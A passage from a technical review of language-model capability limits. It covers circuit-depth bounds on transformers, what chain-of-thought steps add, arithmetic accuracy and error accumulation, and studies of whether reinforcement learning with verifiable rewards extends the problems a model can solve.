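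Retraining from scratch is too expensive to repeat for every news story. Developers can instead collect new facts and train on them in batches, as in the test of SEAL on 200 passages together, so that training on one passage doesn't overwrite the one before. But until a fact's batch is trained, the model can use that fact only if someone puts it in the prompt. Private documents raise a further difficulty, even when their owner supplies them. If several customers share one set of weights, a fact added for one may appear in an answer to another, so the developer would need to maintain separate weights, or at least a separate LoRA correction, for each customer.

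## Computation in one pass and in written steps

Claim 1 covers exact multi-digit arithmetic as well as missing facts. Wang and colleagues argue that no feasible parameters would let a model do such arithmetic, partly because of lower bounds on circuit depth. Such bounds exist, but they limit what a transformer can compute before it writes anything, and the usual version does not rule out multiplication.

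### The depth of one pass

A transformer turns each token into a vector, then updates all the vectors in a series of layers, each with an attention step and a feed-forward step. After the last layer, the vector at the last position determines the next token. A model with 32 layers updates the vectors 32 times in one pass, whether the prompt has ten tokens or ten thousand. A longer prompt only gives each layer more vectors to process in parallel. If each step of a calculation needs the result of the step before, then to be done in one pass, the calculation has to fit into that fixed number of layers.

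Complexity theorists study the same constraint in Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple gates that turn input bits into an output bit. The depth of a circuit is the longest path from an input to the output. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what is known about transformers in terms of these circuits. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that constant-depth circuits can solve with a number of gates at most polynomial in the input length n. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, and each can take any number of inputs. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1, which makes counting possible at constant depth. The class AC⁰ is defined the same way but without majority gates.

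If a transformer processes an input of length n using about log n bits per number, enough to represent a position or a count up to n, one pass can compute only functions in TC⁰. The proof replaces each part of each layer with a small circuit. Attention needs majority gates because it averages over up to n positions. The number of layers does not depend on n, so the stacked circuits have constant depth. If the number of bits stays fixed as the input grows, one pass can compute only functions in AC⁰.

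These theorems hold for every parameter setting, so they are the right kind of result for Claim 1. However, they rule nothing out at any fixed input length, because a large enough circuit can store every answer. Applying them to a specific task also usually requires an unproved assumption. Mathematicians have proved that AC⁰ is smaller than TC⁰, but not that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

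### What written steps add

When a model writes a token and reads it back, it makes another pass through all its layers, and the new pass can build on the result of the last one. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that these extra passes let a transformer imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape, one cell at a time. Each token the transformer writes records one step of the machine, giving its new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To find the symbol under the machine's head, the transformer adds up all the earlier moves to get the current position, finds the last time the head was there, and reads what the machine wrote then.

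The table combines their results with others in the survey, for a transformer with about log n bits of precision.

| Written steps for an input of length n | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Anything a finite automaton can (a machine with a fixed number of states that reads its input once), and some harder problems |
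| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |
| No limit | Anything a Turing machine can |

Schoolbook multiplication of two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps, so it is well within P. Checking a formal proof line by line is also in P, if that is what Wang and colleagues mean by symbolic verification. For each task, some choice of parameters would therefore let a model do it with written reasoning.

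The construction relies on an idealised form of attention and a slight change to how transformers usually rescale their vectors. Its parameters are set by hand, so it does not show that training would find them. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes often takes too much computation to be practical.

Written steps make it possible to carry out a rule, but they don't remove the capacity limit on memorising facts that follow no rule, such as a list of locker codes. Yu, Gao and Zhang (2025) proved in *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* that a transformer needs a number of parameters roughly proportional to N to memorise N arbitrary question-answer pairs, with or without written steps.

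### Multiplication is within the bound

To multiply two n-digit numbers, one can multiply every digit of the first by every digit of the second and add up the results. The n² digit products do not depend on each other, so a circuit can compute them all at once, and majority gates can then add them in constant depth. Multiplication is therefore in TC⁰, as are division and sorting (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026, *Ceiling of a Task*). The standard bound on what a transformer can compute in one pass does not exclude multiplication, even if TC⁰ turns out to be much smaller than P. This does not prove that one fixed transformer can multiply numbers of every length in a single pass, since the known construction for all of TC⁰ uses vectors that get wider as the input grows.

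The stricter bound, for a fixed number of bits, does exclude multiplication, because multiplication can be used to count ones, and circuits in AC⁰ cannot tell whether the number of ones is odd or even. For example, the ones in 1011 can be counted by writing each digit as a two-digit block, 01 00 01 01, and multiplying by 01 01 01 01. The product is 01 01 02 03 02 02 01, and its middle block gives the answer, 3. Longer strings need wider blocks. This bound is the best support for Wang and colleagues' appeal to circuit depth, and it needs no unproved assumption. But it applies only when the model has to answer in one pass. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li et al., 2024) showed that even with fixed precision, T written steps are enough to solve anything that a Boolean circuit with T gates can solve.

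### Shuffling probably is not

Suppose someone rearranges five cups n times, and a model has to say where each cup ends up. Each rearrangement is drawn from a group called A₅, which contains the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce. The model has to combine the n rearrangements into one. Unlike in addition, the order matters, so counting how often each rearrangement occurs is not enough.

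A circuit can combine the rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes a depth of about log n. The task is therefore in NC¹, the class of problems that circuits with two-input gates can solve at that depth. It is also one of the hardest problems in NC¹, so if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, as most theorists believe, no transformer can do it in one pass at every length. Under a slightly stronger version of the same assumption, He and colleagues prove that no fixed number of passes does noticeably better on long lists than guessing, which is right one time in 60. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) derives a similar limit for following one of two chains of links to its end, also assuming that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹.

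He and colleagues trained small transformers on lists of up to 128 rearrangements. Models that wrote down the running result after each rearrangement were right at every length. When the researchers replaced these written steps with filler before the model answered, accuracy fell to 1.5–1.9%, about the same as guessing. Models trained to work without written steps could follow only about the first 8 rearrangements of a long list with two layers, the first 30 with four layers and the first 110 with eight.

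Circuit depth does not explain some of the failures in these experiments. Four-layer models trained to write down only some of the running results, such as every second one, did no better than chance, even though a four-layer model that can follow 30 rearrangements in one pass has more than enough depth to combine two. Another task of the same form, also with 60 possible answers, lies inside TC⁰, so constant-depth circuits can solve it at any length. The one-pass models still reached only 25% on lists of 128. He and colleagues attribute this to training's failure to find the right circuit.

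Larger models often failed even with written reasoning. Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, was given the same task in the form of a list of an object's rotations and a table of what each rotation does. With written reasoning, it was right 62% of the time for four rotations and 29% for eight. A theorem about very long lists cannot explain failures on lists of four. The model's parameters allow it to perform enough steps, but it does not perform them reliably.

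The researchers also replaced the written reasoning with filler in models that were solving ordinary mathematics problems. Accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark dropped by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%. Part of that drop may come from the intervention itself, since reasoning models have rarely been given filler in place of their own reasoning.

### How training misses multiplication

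Evidence that transformers are bad at arithmetic goes back several years. According to Merrill and Sabharwal, Dziri and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 did worse on reasoning problems with longer chains of dependent steps. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that in early work on exact arithmetic, accuracy fell quickly as numbers got longer and carries accumulated, and slightly changing one of the numbers could turn a right answer into a wrong one.

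Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, found out what goes wrong in one simple case, the product of two four-digit numbers. Number the digits from the right, so that a₀ and b₀ are the units. The digits cₖ of the product are then

sₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ (over all i + j = k),
cₖ = (sₖ + rₖ₋₁) mod 10,
rₖ = ⌊(sₖ + rₖ₋₁)/10⌋.

Here rₖ is the carry to the next digit, and there is no carry into the units digit. For 12 × 34, the sums are s₀ = 2 · 4 = 8, s₁ = 2 · 3 + 1 · 4 = 10 and s₂ = 1 · 3 = 3. The units digit is 8, the tens digit is 0 with a carry of 1, and the hundreds digit is 3 + 1 = 4, so the product is 408.

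When multiplying two four-digit numbers, the middle digits of the product are the hardest to get right. The digit c₃ depends directly on four digit products and, through the carry, on six more. A two-layer transformer trained only on problems and their answers got fewer than 1% of products right. It soon learned the first two digits and the last, and later the third, but never the four in between. A 12-layer model did no better. In both models, training had settled on parameters that did not use some of the relevant digits, and small adjustments to those parameters did not fix this.

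The same two-layer network reached 100% accuracy with a different training method, implicit chain of thought. This method starts with training examples that include the written partial products, then removes these a few tokens at a time until only the problem and the answer are left, so the network has to do the intermediate work internally. The researchers found that the first layer picks out pairs of digits and stores their products at earlier positions in the text, and the second layer collects the products needed to compute the next digit. The network also learned to multiply without seeing any written steps when the researchers made a simpler change, adding the running value sₖ + rₖ₋₁ as a training target for it to predict.

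Parameters that could do four-digit multiplication therefore existed in a tiny network, but ordinary training did not find them. In Wang and colleagues' terms, the task was outside Θ_feasible for ordinary training but inside it for another training method.

### From one length to every length

A network that multiplies four-digit numbers perfectly may still fail on five digits. Developers want models trained on short problems to solve longer ones too, which is called length generalisation. Models do this unevenly, even when they write out their work. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports accuracies of 97.7–99.6% on two-digit arithmetic at three checkpoints, with lower scores at four and six digits. Length and carries do not fully predict difficulty, however. A set of problems built to have long chains of carries was the easiest,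 at 96.8–100%, while a set with misleading carry patterns was the hardest, at 65.6–73.8%.

No finite set of test problems can show directly that a model is right at every length. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) addresses this by restricting what the model sees. A small program lays out the problem on a grid, as a child would on squared paper, and shows the model three cells at a time. The model sees nothing else, not even its own earlier steps. In one pass, it outputs a digit, any carry or borrow, and the next operation. The program writes these on the grid and moves to the next cells, but never works out a digit of the result.

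The number of possible views is then finite. In column addition, for example, each of two cells holds one of ten digits or a blank, and there either is or isn't a carry, which gives 11 × 11 × 2 = 242 views. All the procedures together have 2,446 views. Mohsenvand gave a computer-checked proof that if the model is right on every view and the surrounding program is correct, the answer to every problem will be right, whatever the problem's length.

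The model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, has under a billion parameters. It passed 12 of the 2,446 views before training and all of them after fine-tuning with a low-rank correction, with enough margin to tolerate small rounding errors. The fine-tuned model can add, subtract, multiply, divide and take square roots exactly, though a division to ten decimal places takes about seven seconds on a laptop. An early version of the correction lowered the model's score on an instruction-following test by 16.4 points, so Mohsenvand added a switch that turns the correction off when the model is not using the grid.

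It is debatable whether this is a parameter-based method, because the weights supply every digit but the grid serves as external memory and the program controls where the model reads. It does show that a model can learn an exact rule for each step, which is what Claim 1 puts in doubt.

Ordinary written reasoning cannot have this guarantee in general, because each step can read all the earlier ones. Mohsenvand proves this with an artificial model that follows the correct rule but has one attention head that favors a wrong answer, with an effect that grows with the length of the text. For any finite set of tests, the effect can be made too weak to change any of the answers but still strong enough to cause an error on some longer problem. Nothing suggests that trained models are built like this. The proof shows only that passing tests up to a given length does not guarantee correct answers at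 greater lengths.

### Long arithmetic in late 2026

Mohsenvand also gave ten language models 220 problems, with up to 32,768 tokens for each answer. The problems were sums of numbers with 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits, with 20 problems for each length. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 216 and Gemini 4 Argon solved 207. Their only errors were on sums of numbers with 300 or 1,000 digits. Five open-weight models solved between 149 and 199, and failed mostly because they ran out of tokens on the longest problems. The grid-based model solved all 220.

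Wang and colleagues use twenty-digit multiplication as their example of a request that needs a calculator. Three commercial models have now each solved 20 out of 20 such problems without one. At 95% confidence, a perfect score on 20 problems is compatible with a true error rate of up to 14%. Showing with the same confidence that the error rate is below 5% would take 59 correct answers in a row.

The remaining mistakes are hard to notice. GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong sums were complete answers in the same form as its correct ones, and it had plenty of tokens left. A calculator or code interpreter would have prevented these mistakes, and it takes less computation than thousands of tokens of written work. That efficiency is now a better reason to use a tool than the claim that models can't do such sums without one.

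### How small errors add up

Multiplying two twenty-digit numbers by the school method takes 20 × 20 = 400 digit products. If a model gets each one right with probability 0.999, and errors are independent, the chance that all 400 are right is

0.999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67.

So a model that is wrong once in a thousand steps gets about a third of these problems wrong, not counting mistakes in the additions. To get 99% of them right, it can be wrong only once in about 40,000 steps. The table shows the same calculation for other lengths.

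| Accuracy per digit product | 4 × 4 digits (16 products) | 20 × 20 digits (400) | 100 × 100 digits (10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 85% | 1.8% | almost 0% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 67% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 96% | 37% |

The sums of 300 and 1,000 digits in Mohsenvand's comparison have 26,000 columns in total. If each of GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong answers came from a single slip, it made about one slip per 8,700 columns. That is very accurate, but at that rate a sum of 10,000 digits would still contain more than one slip on average.

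This kind of failure differs from a ceiling because some accuracy per step is good enough for any given length and tolerance, and training can keep raising that accuracy. But any fixed error rate above zero eventually leads to a mistake as the steps add up, so a model that has to be right at every length needs exact steps or some way of catching mistakes.

### Voting and checking

The simplest remedy is to solve the problem several times and take the most common answer. If each attempt at the twenty-digit product is right with probability 0.67, a strict majority of five independent attempts is right about 80% of the time. In practice, wrong products will seldom agree with each other, so two correct attempts are usually enough to make the right answer the most common one. At least two of the five attempts are right about 96% of the time.

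Voting on each step works much better. If a model computes every digit product three times and takes the majority, the error rate per step falls from one in a thousand to about three in a million. All 400 products are then correct about 99.9% of the time, for three times the work instead of five. Both calculations assume that errors are independent. If a model has learned the wrong value for 7 × 8, it will repeat the error in every attempt, and voting won't correct it.

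A check can take even less computation. A product's remainder on division by 9 must match the remainder predicted from its two factors, and adding up digits gives all of these remainders. This test misses about one random error in nine. If the model repeats the multiplication until the answer passes, its accuracy rises from 67% to about 95%, with 1.4 attempts on average. In a system for school algebra built on the grid-based model, Mohsenvand checked the solutions of equations by substituting them back. The checks rejected all 200 wrong solutions planted as a test. When Mohsenvand instead corrupted one intermediate number in each of 200 runs, the checks rejected 185, and in the other 15 the final answer was still correct.

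Models can also check written reasoning, within limits that He and colleagues derive from the same circuit theory. If each step follows from a few earlier ones by a simple rule, a model can check all the steps in parallel in a single pass. If the text skips the hard part and gives only the conclusion, the model would have to solve the problem itself in that pass. Showing every step therefore makes an answer easier to verify as well as to produce.

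### Getting easy questions right every time

Models also fail occasionally on tasks far simpler than long multiplication. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer in about a minute, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, and the questions in a family differ only in details such as names or layout. Each model answered every question six times, without tools.

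The five best models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try. The researchers' main measure is much stricter and requires four correct answers out of four on all four questions in a family. For a question that a model answered correctly c times out of six, they estimate the chance of four correct answers in a row as

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from c. A single mistake in six tries reduces this from 100% to 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying the four values in a family gives its score. On this measure the five best models averaged 85.8%, from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

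GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes are concentrated in a few questions that it nearly always gets wrong. It is right on 97.8% of single tries. If its errors were independent, all 16 tries would succeed only 70% of the time, well below the actual 92.4%. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall comes from questions that a model failed six times out of six, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right. Voting could help with the latter, but it would do almost nothing for Astra.

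Kelly and colleagues conclude that the best models rarely lack the underlying ability, since they solve nearly every family of questions at least once. That measure is generous, because one correct answer to any of a family's four questions is enough. Even the five best models had a 2–3% chance of failing an individual question on all four tries. However, when a model failed one question in a family, it usually got the other three right every time, which suggests that it had the general skill and that a detail of the question caused the failure.

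Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. Extra reasoning helps little with these. Reducing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low lowered its score on mathematical and symbolic questions by 42.4 points, but its score on vision questions by only 3.1. One likely reason is that written steps can only use what the model has already taken from the image. If it has merged two overlapping keys into one, counting again more carefully gives the same number. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses.

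Another 8% of the wrong answers were to altered versions of familiar questions, such as a well-known riddle with one condition changed. The models gave the answer to the original. These are clearly out-of-distribution failures, because the altered riddle is rare in the training data while the original is common.

The exam overstates how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had got wrong. People working alone with pen and paper answered 90.8% of the original questions in the final set correctly, a lower score than the best models got on a single try. They did worst on logic and arithmetic and best on pictures, while the models did the reverse.

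## Whether reinforcement learning extends what a model can solve

Reinforcement learning rewards a model's successful attempts, and it can often make the model more reliable on problems it solves only occasionally. Researchers disagree about whether it also lets the model solve problems it could not solve before. If it only improves reliability, pretraining determines which problems the model can solve, and reinforcement learning cannot add to them.

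### From checked answers to changed parameters

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses problems whose answers a program can check, for example by comparing a number with an answer key or by running code against tests. In a common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes a group of answers to the same problem, each with its own written reasoning. The program gives the i-th answer a reward rᵢ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then computes an "advantage" for each answer,

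Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄)/σ,

where r̄ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation. A small change to the parameters makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable.

Suppose two answers out of eight are right. The average reward is 0.25 and σ is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes the whole text of a right answer more probable, including any mistakes in its reasoning, because the program checked only the result. If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

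### Counting the problems a model can reach

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR by their pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. To estimate it for one problem, they drew n answers, counted the c correct ones, and calculated

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

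The fraction is the chance that k answers picked at random from the n are all wrong. If 2 answers out of 128 are right, pass@1 is 1.6% and pass@64 is 75%.

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. With k in the hundreds, pass@k comes closer to measuring which problems a model can solve at all, so researchers use it to look for the limits of a model's ability. The measure is lenient because one correct answer in k attempts is enough, much as one definition of a knowledge boundary requires only one successful phrasing. With an astronomically large k, even random tokens would produce a solution, so Yue and colleagues kept k to at most 1,024.

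Even that can overstate what a model can solve when answers are short. The answers in AIME, an American school mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, like the locker codes. Random guessing would answer 23% of the problems correctly within 256 tries and 64% within 1,024.

### Base models catch up

Yue and colleagues tested models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better on a single attempt, but as the number of attempts per problem grew, the original models caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

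They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it as training went on. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
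| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Single-attempt accuracy on the training problems more than quadrupled, but the number of problems the model could solve given many attempts slowly shrank. There were exceptions to this pattern. On MATH500, an easier benchmark, pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) rose by a point before falling below its starting value. Of the six training algorithms the researchers compared, three matched or slightly exceeded the original model's 69.1% on new problems.

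The same pattern appears in individual problems. On AIME 2024, one original model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. After training, it solved 19, all of them among the original 23. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the trained model failed to solve four that the original could solve, and solved one that the original could not. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR helps a model find solutions it could already reach more often, but does not give it new ways of reasoning.

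### A theorem that needs a threshold

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, offer a theoretical reason. RLVR rewards only answers that the model produces. If the original model gives a correct answer a probability of exactly zero, it will never produce that answer, so training can never reward it. Their support-preservation theorem states that the trained model also gives that answer zero probability.

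Taken literally, the theorem excludes almost no correct answers. A language model turns its scores for possible next tokens into probabilities with the softmax function, which never outputs exactly zero, so every correct answer that fits within the length limit has some probability, however small. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and replace zero with a threshold, such as 1 in 10,000, below which an answer is unlikely to appear in training.

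The next table shows why a threshold makes sense. It gives the chance of at least one right answer among 8, 256 or 8,192 independent samples. A typical training group has about eight samples.

| Chance that one answer is right | 8 samples | 256 samples | 8,192 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 57% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 7.7% | 92% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 23% | almost 100% |
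| 1 in 10,000 | 0.08% | 2.5% | 56% |

If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, training with eight samples per visit would have to visit the problem about 1,250 times to see one correct answer, so there is almost nothing to reinforce. This limit comes from the sampling budget, and a larger budget would raise it. Sampling also can't prove that a model is unable to solve a problem. After 8,192 failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1 in 2,700, at 95% confidence.

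The second row helps explain how training can make a model stop solving some problems. With a success rate of 1 in 100, the original model nearly always gets credit at k = 256, yet more than nine in ten training groups contain no correct answer. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that the losses are concentrated on such rarely solved problems. It proposes training normally on problems that the original model solves often enough, and keeping the model close to its original behaviour on the risky ones. In a test with 3,000 prompts, this preserved rare correct solutions that ordinary GRPO lost.

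Rewarding correct answers does not inherently cause such losses. In a later version of their paper, Wu and colleagues consider ideal training that multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a problem by the same factor and then rescales. If 10% of answers are right and the factor before rescaling is 9, the share of right answers rises to 50%. Under such training, pass@k cannot fall for any k. The losses must therefore come from differences between real training and this ideal, such as small groups and parameters shared between problems.

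Shared parameters also weaken this limit, because training on easier problems can change the probability of a solution that the model has never sampled. It might raise a success rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, after which the solution starts to appear in training groups. It might equally lower the rate. The theorem does not determine which will happen, so it has to be tested by experiment.

### Right answers with wrong reasoning

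One reply to Yue and colleagues is that pass@k overstates what the original models can solve because it counts lucky answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both its reasoning and its final answer are correct. The paper compares Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RLVR, using an 8-billion-parameter model to judge each piece of reasoning several times.

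The original model caught up with the trained one on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found. But the trained model stayed ahead on the stricter measure for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, up to K = 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because that competition took place after the original model's training cutoff. The two models differed little on two easier benchmarks, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

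Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding answers should improve reasoning. Let p be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning leads to a right answer, and β the same chance for flawed reasoning. In a large group, the average advantages are

(1 − p)(α − β)/σ for sound reasoning, and −p(α − β)/σ for flawed reasoning.

If α is greater than β, training favours sound reasoning on average, even though the checking program doesn't evaluate the reasoning. With p = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the averages are about +1.46 for sound reasoning and −0.36 for flawed reasoning. This explains how sound reasoning becomes more common once the model sometimes produces it, but not how it first appears, so it is compatible with the view that training is limited to what the base model can already produce. Training also still rewards individual answers that are correct by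 luck. In the study's own training run, many correct answers to easy problems still rested on flawed reasoning after 180 steps.

The two groups disagree about how often the original models reach correct answers by luck. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning themselves for a few of the hardest problems. On six such problems from AIME 2024, the original 7-billion-parameter model had at least one sound solution to five, and the trained model to four. Six problems are too few to settle the disagreement, and one of the solutions they print as correct shows that soundness is hard to judge. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The model sets up the right equation, but adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the final answer, 73, is correct. Whether this solution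 counts as sound depends on how strictly the judge treats arithmetic errors when the method is right.

No outside information entered training in this reply beyond the problems and their answer key, since the judge model graded only the results.

### Supplying the first success

An answer key gives a model outside information, though slowly. RLVR could eventually teach a model the locker code, because the checking program contains the code and would reward the right guess. But checking a guess with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right conveys only about 0.011 bits on average, whereas a worked solution shows the model every step at once.

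Yue and colleagues found that training on worked solutions from a much stronger model extends what a model can solve. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 had a higher pass@k than before distillation at every k they tested.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, use much less help from a teacher model. They first sample 256 answers to each training problem to find the problems that the model rarely or never solves. The teacher writes solutions to between 20 and 43 problems near the limit of what the model can solve, and the researchers briefly train the model on these solutions with supervised fine-tuning. They then run ordinary GRPO on a set of problems chosen to include enough that the model can sometimes solve. They repeat this cycle three times.

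Across five models and three benchmarks, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 test problems that the original models had failed in all 256 attempts, the trained models solved 226. The trained models failed 350 problems in total, so 38 of those must be problems the original models had solved.

Ordinary RLVR's results varied widely around the average. It lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's pass@256 on MATH500 from 73.6% to 55.4%, but raised Qwen3-8B's on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly more than the curriculum did. In the Qwen3-8B case, checked answers were enough to extend the measured boundary without a teacher.

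Some of the starting scores are suspiciously low, though. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which Wen and colleagues trusted to judge competition mathematics, solved only 16.7% of AIME 2024 within 256 attempts before training. That is less than the 23% expected from random guessing. A limit on answer length or a formatting problem may have lowered its score. If so, some of the improvement comes from learning to finish an answer and format it correctly.

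*Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) instead adds worked examples to the prompt during training. At first, half of the problems come with two examples each. This share falls steadily to zero, so by the end the model must solve every problem without them. The method beat ordinary GRPO on all five kinds of puzzle tested, with both 3-billion-parameter models, by 1.3 to 22.3 percentage points. Another test used Q, a programming language used in finance that is rare in public code. A 7-billion-parameter model that had already received extra pretraining on Q solved none of the test problems. Ordinary GRPO raised its success rate to 5.0%, and GRPO with the examples raised it to 26.3%.

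Ordinary GRPO had mostly taught the model to write valid Q code, which it did 89% of the time, compared with 81% for the model trained with examples. The examples helped that model write programs that did what the problem asked. But with a different training algorithm, examples lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's score on a matrix puzzle from 8.7% to 1.7%.

These results involved outside information, namely 50 verified programs for Q and reasoning written by GPT-5.2 for the puzzles. The scores are also for single attempts, so they don't show whether the original model would have caught up if given thousands of attempts.

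### Longer training

Most of the training runs that Yue and colleagues studied were short, so it remained unclear whether a model trained for longer would eventually beat the original. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer on a mixture of tasks, and reports gains of 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. These figures do not measure performance at large k. Wu and colleagues tested performance at large k with ProRL-1.5B, another product of prolonged training from the same starting model. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved for puzzle types from a collection that ProRL's developers used in training.

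| Puzzle | Original, 1 attempt | ProRL, 1 attempt | Original, 1,024 attempts | ProRL, 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring a 20-point graph | 0 | 88 | 41 | 100 |
| Dice probabilities | 0 | 18 | 48 | 100 |
| Planning how to move boxes | 2 | 10 | 25 | 37 |
| Family relationships | 14 | 84 | 100 | 88 |
| Counting animals' legs | 4 | 28 | 40 | 30 |

Whether training extended what the model can solve depends on the puzzle and the number of attempts. At 1,024 attempts, ProRL seems to have gained a great deal on dice and graph colouring, but the original model solved every dice puzzle by 8,192 attempts and 90% of the graph puzzles by 4,096. On box-moving, ProRL was still ahead at 16,384 attempts, by 49% to 35%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the original model can often do the separate parts of such a task but rarely gets them all right together. They had already corrected for many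 formatting errors that would have counted against the original model.

On standard benchmarks, the losses outweighed the gains. With up to 8,192 attempts per question, ProRL solved 36 questions that the original model could not and failed 163 that the original could solve. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a model with 14 billion parameters, gained 16 and lost 23, a difference small enough to be chance. Longer training therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can solve more problems. In another run by Wu and colleagues, the gains on one benchmark shrank from 13 problems to 5 between steps 30 and 300, while the losses grew from 22 to 61.

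ProRL's reinforcement learning used only problems and automatic checks, but its starting model had been distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and so had already learned from a teacher's reasoning.

### Combining skills

A model might also solve new problems by combining skills it already has. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins existing problems so that the answer to the first is needed to solve the second. Training on these pairs improved accuracy on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 69% over eight attempts, compared with 40% after ordinary training on single problems. The method needs no teacher, only existing problems and their answers. But the model could already solve many three-problem chains after ordinary training, so the result is evidence of better reliability on longer chains and only weak evidence about whether training raises the limit of what the model can solve.

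Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, distinguish a model's ability to combine skills in new ways from its ability to solve longer problems. They use Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Solutions differ in structure. For example, (a + b) × (c − d) splits the computation evenly between the two sides, while a − (b × (c + d)) puts most of it on the right. After reinforcement learning guided only by the reward, the model could handle more numbers than in training and use structures it had never practised. It learned the evenly split structures first and remained weak on those with most of the computation on the right.

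Other experiments found limits. In *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025), models that had seen two operations only separately in pretraining scored 0% on the two combined, and reinforcement learning did not help. It helped when the pretraining data included a modest share of combined examples. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a model to write simulations of bouncing objects. The model learned to combine skills it had practised separately, but its score stayed near zero on qualitatively new kinds of motion, such as perfectly periodic paths.

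These results fit the idea of a threshold. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a combination of skills that the model occasionally gets right, but when the success rate is close to zero, there are almost no successes to reinforce. The evidence is still thin. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) notes that most research on combining skills has studied prompting or supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning.

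### Proofs of open problems

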